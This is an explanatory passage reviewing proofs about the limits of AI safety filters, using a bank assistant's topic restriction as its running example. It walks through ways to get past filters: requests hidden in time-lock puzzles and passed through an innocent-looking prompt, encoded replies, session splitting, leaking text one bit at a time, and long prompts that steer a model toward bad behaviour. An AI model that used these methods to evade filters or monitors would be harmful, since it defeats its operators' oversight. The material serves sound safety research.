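Cryptographers believe that nobody can skip steps without knowing the two prime numbers, *p* and *q*, whose product is *n*. The puzzle's setter knows them, and can replace the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder on division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). With *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the exponent is 1,024, and its remainder on division by 60 is 4. The setter calculates 2⁴ = 16, while everyone else has to square ten times to get the same answer. Real puzzles use much larger primes and many more squarings.

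The proof has three steps:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. Anyone without time to solve the puzzle sees only random-looking bits.
2. Programs that write text use random bits to choose their words. The attacker gives the puzzle's bits to a program that writes harmless prompts, so the resulting prompt looks harmless too.
3. The guarded model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request.

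If a fast filter could distinguish this prompt from a harmless one, it could also distinguish the puzzle from random bits without solving it, which contradicts the assumption.

The filter fails because it has less computing time than the model. With as much time, it could solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues consider this gap realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model could replace the model. Their updated version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds that large filters are slow and expensive. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a filter with more computing time than the model fails, though such collusion would be unusual.

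A filter that rewords prompts may not help either. Some developers hide a statistical watermark in generated text to identify its source. Ball and colleagues prove that if such a watermark can survive the filter's rewording, so can a hidden request.

The theorem shows that a model with this weakness exists, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct is contrived. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the result by suggesting that every filtered model has a hole. In practice, the theorem means that a company selling one filter that takes little compute, for use with any model, can't promise that the filter will always work.

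Gradual steering doesn't depend on this kind of concealment. The student's messages mean what they appear to mean, and a person reading the transcript could probably see where the conversation was going. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a classifier that stops gradual steering. It does show that session scope can't solve every problem, because a filter that uses little compute could read the whole conversation and still not recognise a request locked in a puzzle.

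The theorem also doesn't cover probes like Anthropic's, which read the guarded model's activations and might detect the request after the model has unlocked it. This fits Ball and colleagues' conclusion that safety requires access to a model's internals.

### Answers whose harm appears only later

Ball and colleagues prove a separate result for filters that read both the prompt and the answer, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. They construct a model whose answers have harmful consequences, yet no practical filter can distinguish them from a safe model's answers.

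The proof defines harm using an "oracle", which represents what would happen if somebody acted on the answer. Neither the model nor the filter has access to it. The answer contains a puzzle that takes much longer to solve than the answer took to write, and the oracle classifies the answer based on what the puzzle hides. A more realistic example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client.

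Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. This helps the bank, because an essay on the First World War is easy to recognise. A model could hide the essay in a puzzle, but in this proof the time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the model's running time, so the student would not recover the essay before it was due.

### Codes and combinations of permitted answers

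Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, begin with Rice's theorem, a classic result that no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So even in principle, no filter can always tell whether a program is malware.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues concede that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real computers, which have limited memory. Their revised version, *Position* (2024), repeats the concession but still concludes that no algorithm can universally decide from a text's content whether to permit it. That conclusion doesn't follow for a topic restriction, because a history essay isn't a program, and for texts of limited length, a complete list of the right decisions exists in principle, though nobody could write it.

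Their second argument does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its answer with any reversible code, that the filter checks only the reply, and that an encoded forbidden text is still forbidden if the user can decode it. For any permitted reply and any forbidden one, some code turns the forbidden reply into the permitted one. The filter can't detect whether the user has that code, so it has to forbid the permitted reply too. The same is true of every other permitted reply, so the filter must either forbid everything or permit everything.

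By this reasoning, "Your mortgage payment is due on Friday" could be an encoded essay on trench warfare. But a code that turned one particular essay into that sentence would have to contain the essay, so a student who had the code wouldn't need the bank's assistant. An ordinary cipher doesn't require having the essay in advance, but its output usually looks like gibberish. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that the strict result doesn't apply to checks that examine inputs and outputs together, as exchange classifiers do.

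They also show how a user could ask for harmless parts of something forbidden in separate sessions and then assemble them. This technique, called session splitting, can defeat any filter that judges each answer separately. The threat is limited because the user has to know how the parts fit together. For example, a model that can output single letters could supply every letter of an essay, but only to a student who already knew which letters to ask for.

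Even if a filter permitted only two replies, a model that follows instructions well enough could use one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1, and send a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a 3,000-character essay would take 24,000 replies.

Gradual steering can keep every answer on topic and still produce forbidden content when the answers are combined, as with the bank customer whose questions about inflation add up to an economics essay. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) defines a guarantee for this situation, which limits how much forbidden information a user can expect to gain from a fixed number of questions. A system can provide this guarantee by returning blank replies at random, more often when an answer might reveal more.

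They prove that guarantees of this kind always make the model less useful, because honest users want some of the same information. To stop customers from assembling an economics essay, the bank would have to not answer some savers' questions about inflation.

### How a long prompt draws out rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study the model without a filter. They treat it as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (*P*₋) and one well behaved (*P*₊):

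*P* = *αP*₋ + (1 − *α*)*P*₊

Here *α* is the weight of the bad source before the user types anything. Each sentence typical of the bad source makes the text more likely to continue in the same way. Much as in a naive Bayes spam filter, each sentence adds more than *β* on average to the log-odds of the bad source. A larger *β* means the two sources are easier to tell apart.

Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to 1 and assume that the bad source's average score never rises above some negative number *γ*, whatever the prompt. They prove that some prompt of the following length, in sentences, will bring the whole model's average score below *γ* + *ε*:

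length = (1/*β*) × [ln(1/*α*) + ln(1/*ε*) + ln 4]

The table gives the length for some invented values, with *ε* = 0.1:

| Initial weight of the bad source, *α* | *β* | Sentences needed |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2 | 9 |
| One in a trillion | 2 | 16 |
| One in a trillion | 10 | 4 |

Making the bad source a million times rarer adds only seven sentences. The last row illustrates a possible side effect of safety training. The estimated *β* was five times higher for a model with safety training than for one without it, and Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out.

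The paper summarises the theorem as applying to any behaviour with some remaining probability, but the assumptions also require the behaviour to come from a source that remains bad, and distinguishable from the good source, whatever the prompt. An assistant that occasionally mentions a war and then returns to banking may not have a source like that.

The researchers couldn't extract a bad source from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and used its text as prompts for the original. The original lost its good behaviour after about three sentences of this text, close to what the theory predicted. The test covered attitudes such as agreeableness, so it isn't direct evidence about topic restrictions.

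A bank would probably start with a larger *α*, because general-purpose models learn mostly from text that isn't about banking. Its main protection might be the system prompt, but Wolf and colleagues prove that a system prompt only increases the length needed, roughly in proportion to its own length. Generating 100 replies and choosing the best-behaved one adds just over two sentences to the length needed when *β* is 2.

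The paper also proves a version for conversations, in which the user needs more text than in a single prompt. The model's early replies probably come from the good source, and because they become part of the conversation, they shift the odds back toward that source. By the paper's estimates, the user may need roughly 1.5 to 3 additional sentences for each sentence the model writes, so 20 well-behaved sentences from the model could require 30 to 60 more from the user. These lengths are sufficient for the proof, but shorter conversations may also work.

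This could help explain why repeated rephrasing did so poorly in Li and colleagues' experiment, since every refusal would count in favour of the good source. Gradual steering largely avoids refusals. Replies that drift off topic might even shift the odds in the user's favour, which would fit Crescendo's reliance on the model's own text, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length may help in theory, because it takes longer prompts to make better-behaved models misbehave. In practice, the limit might have to be very tight, since many steered conversations still worked after Wei and colleagues shortened them.

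### How much the worst cases matter

One reply to these proofs is that their worst cases may not resemble real use. A bank's model probably doesn't look for puzzles hidden in its customers' choice of words. Ball and colleagues answer that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. They cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain, in which a thief used a seemingly contrived flaw to steal more than $60 million.

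In small tests for the 2026 version, Ball and colleagues also found that real filters missed many jailbreak attempts, and usually missed more when the requests were encoded. These results show that current filters have gaps, but not that the gaps are unavoidable. Still, Glukhov and colleagues' assumption that models can follow complicated encoding instructions will become more realistic as models improve.

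An incomplete filter can also be useful. Glukhov and colleagues accept that filters make attacks harder, and for a topic restriction that may be enough. A student who could write the essay in three hours has no reason to spend 30 hours getting past the bank's filter. The added difficulty is less reassuring when the information concerns weapons, or when somebody has already published a method that works.

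The bank could also refuse anything it can't read. That would stop many simple codes, but it could also block customers who legitimately paste in account numbers and transaction references, which look random too. The rule wouldn't stop the hidden requests in Ball and colleagues' proof, because those look like ordinary prompts.

The bank could avoid that problem by having customers choose from a short menu. Choosing one of 16 buttons conveys only four bits, which is too little to hide a request in. The proof would no longer apply, because it assumes a very large number of harmless prompts, but customers could no longer ask questions in their own words.

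### Why the existing certificates still hold

VALID bounds the probability of each particular reply, whatever the prompt, so it works without recognising harmful requests. A request hidden in a puzzle could reach the main model, but if the model replied with a plain essay on the war, that essay would still have to pass the comparison with the guide. VALID might, however, send a reply with a message hidden in ordinary-looking banking text. The bound would still be correct, because it covers the probability of the words and not what somebody could decode from them.

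Wolf and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict VALID either, because it applies to the main model alone, without the guide's check.

Erase-and-check guarantees only that adding a limited number of tokens won't hide a request the filter already detects. In Ball and colleagues' proof, the filter never detects the hidden request, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Statistical certificates are also compatible with these proofs. In Ball and colleagues' construction, harmless prompts almost never trigger the hidden behaviour. A tester could sample millions of them without a failure and correctly certify a very low failure rate for ordinary users, but the certificate wouldn't cover an attacker who knew how to make the puzzle.

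### What a guarantee costs in usefulness

The bank could get a complete guarantee by writing a fixed list of answers and limiting the model to choosing among them. Glukhov and colleagues describe a version with blanks for details such as names and dates. If the bank wrote 500 answers, its staff could read every one. Even a user who completely fooled the model could then get only a wrong answer from the list, not an essay on the war.

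The blanks must contain only data from the bank's records, or a user might get off-topic text into them and break the guarantee. The bank should also leave out answers such as "Yes", which can be off-topic depending on the question.

Checking every combination of answers would be much harder, because 500 answers can form about 31 trillion sequences of five. A capable model could also use its choices as a code, as in the example with two permitted replies. The bank could prevent this by using a simple classifier that can't write an essay. If it also limited customers to approved questions, it could replace the model with a lookup table. Glukhov and colleagues note that such a table would be far less useful than a language model.

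At the other extreme, an unrestricted model can answer almost anything, but the bank can't prove a useful limit on the model's off-topic replies that holds for every prompt.

VALID is between these extremes. It lets the model write new answers, but it refuses some permitted ones and checks how likely the words are instead of what they mean.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, make a different trade-off by comparing several models. Their system generates a reply with a randomly chosen model and calculates how probable that reply is under each model. It usually rejects a reply that is much more probable under one model than under the others, because the reply may contain something hidden. After *R* rejections, it declines to answer.

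They prove that the total probability of an unsafe reply is at most *R* times the average for the safest models in the group. If those models go off topic once in 10,000 replies on average and *R* is 10, the system does so at most once in 1,000. Unlike VALID's bound, this one covers all unsafe replies together, but it applies to one prompt at a time, so a steered conversation that worked on every model would raise the bound.

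This method also leaves some questions unanswered. After ten attempts per question, the system fails to answer about 0.1% of questions if it accepts half of the replies it considers, and about 60% if it accepts 5%. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may agree too little for the method to work well.
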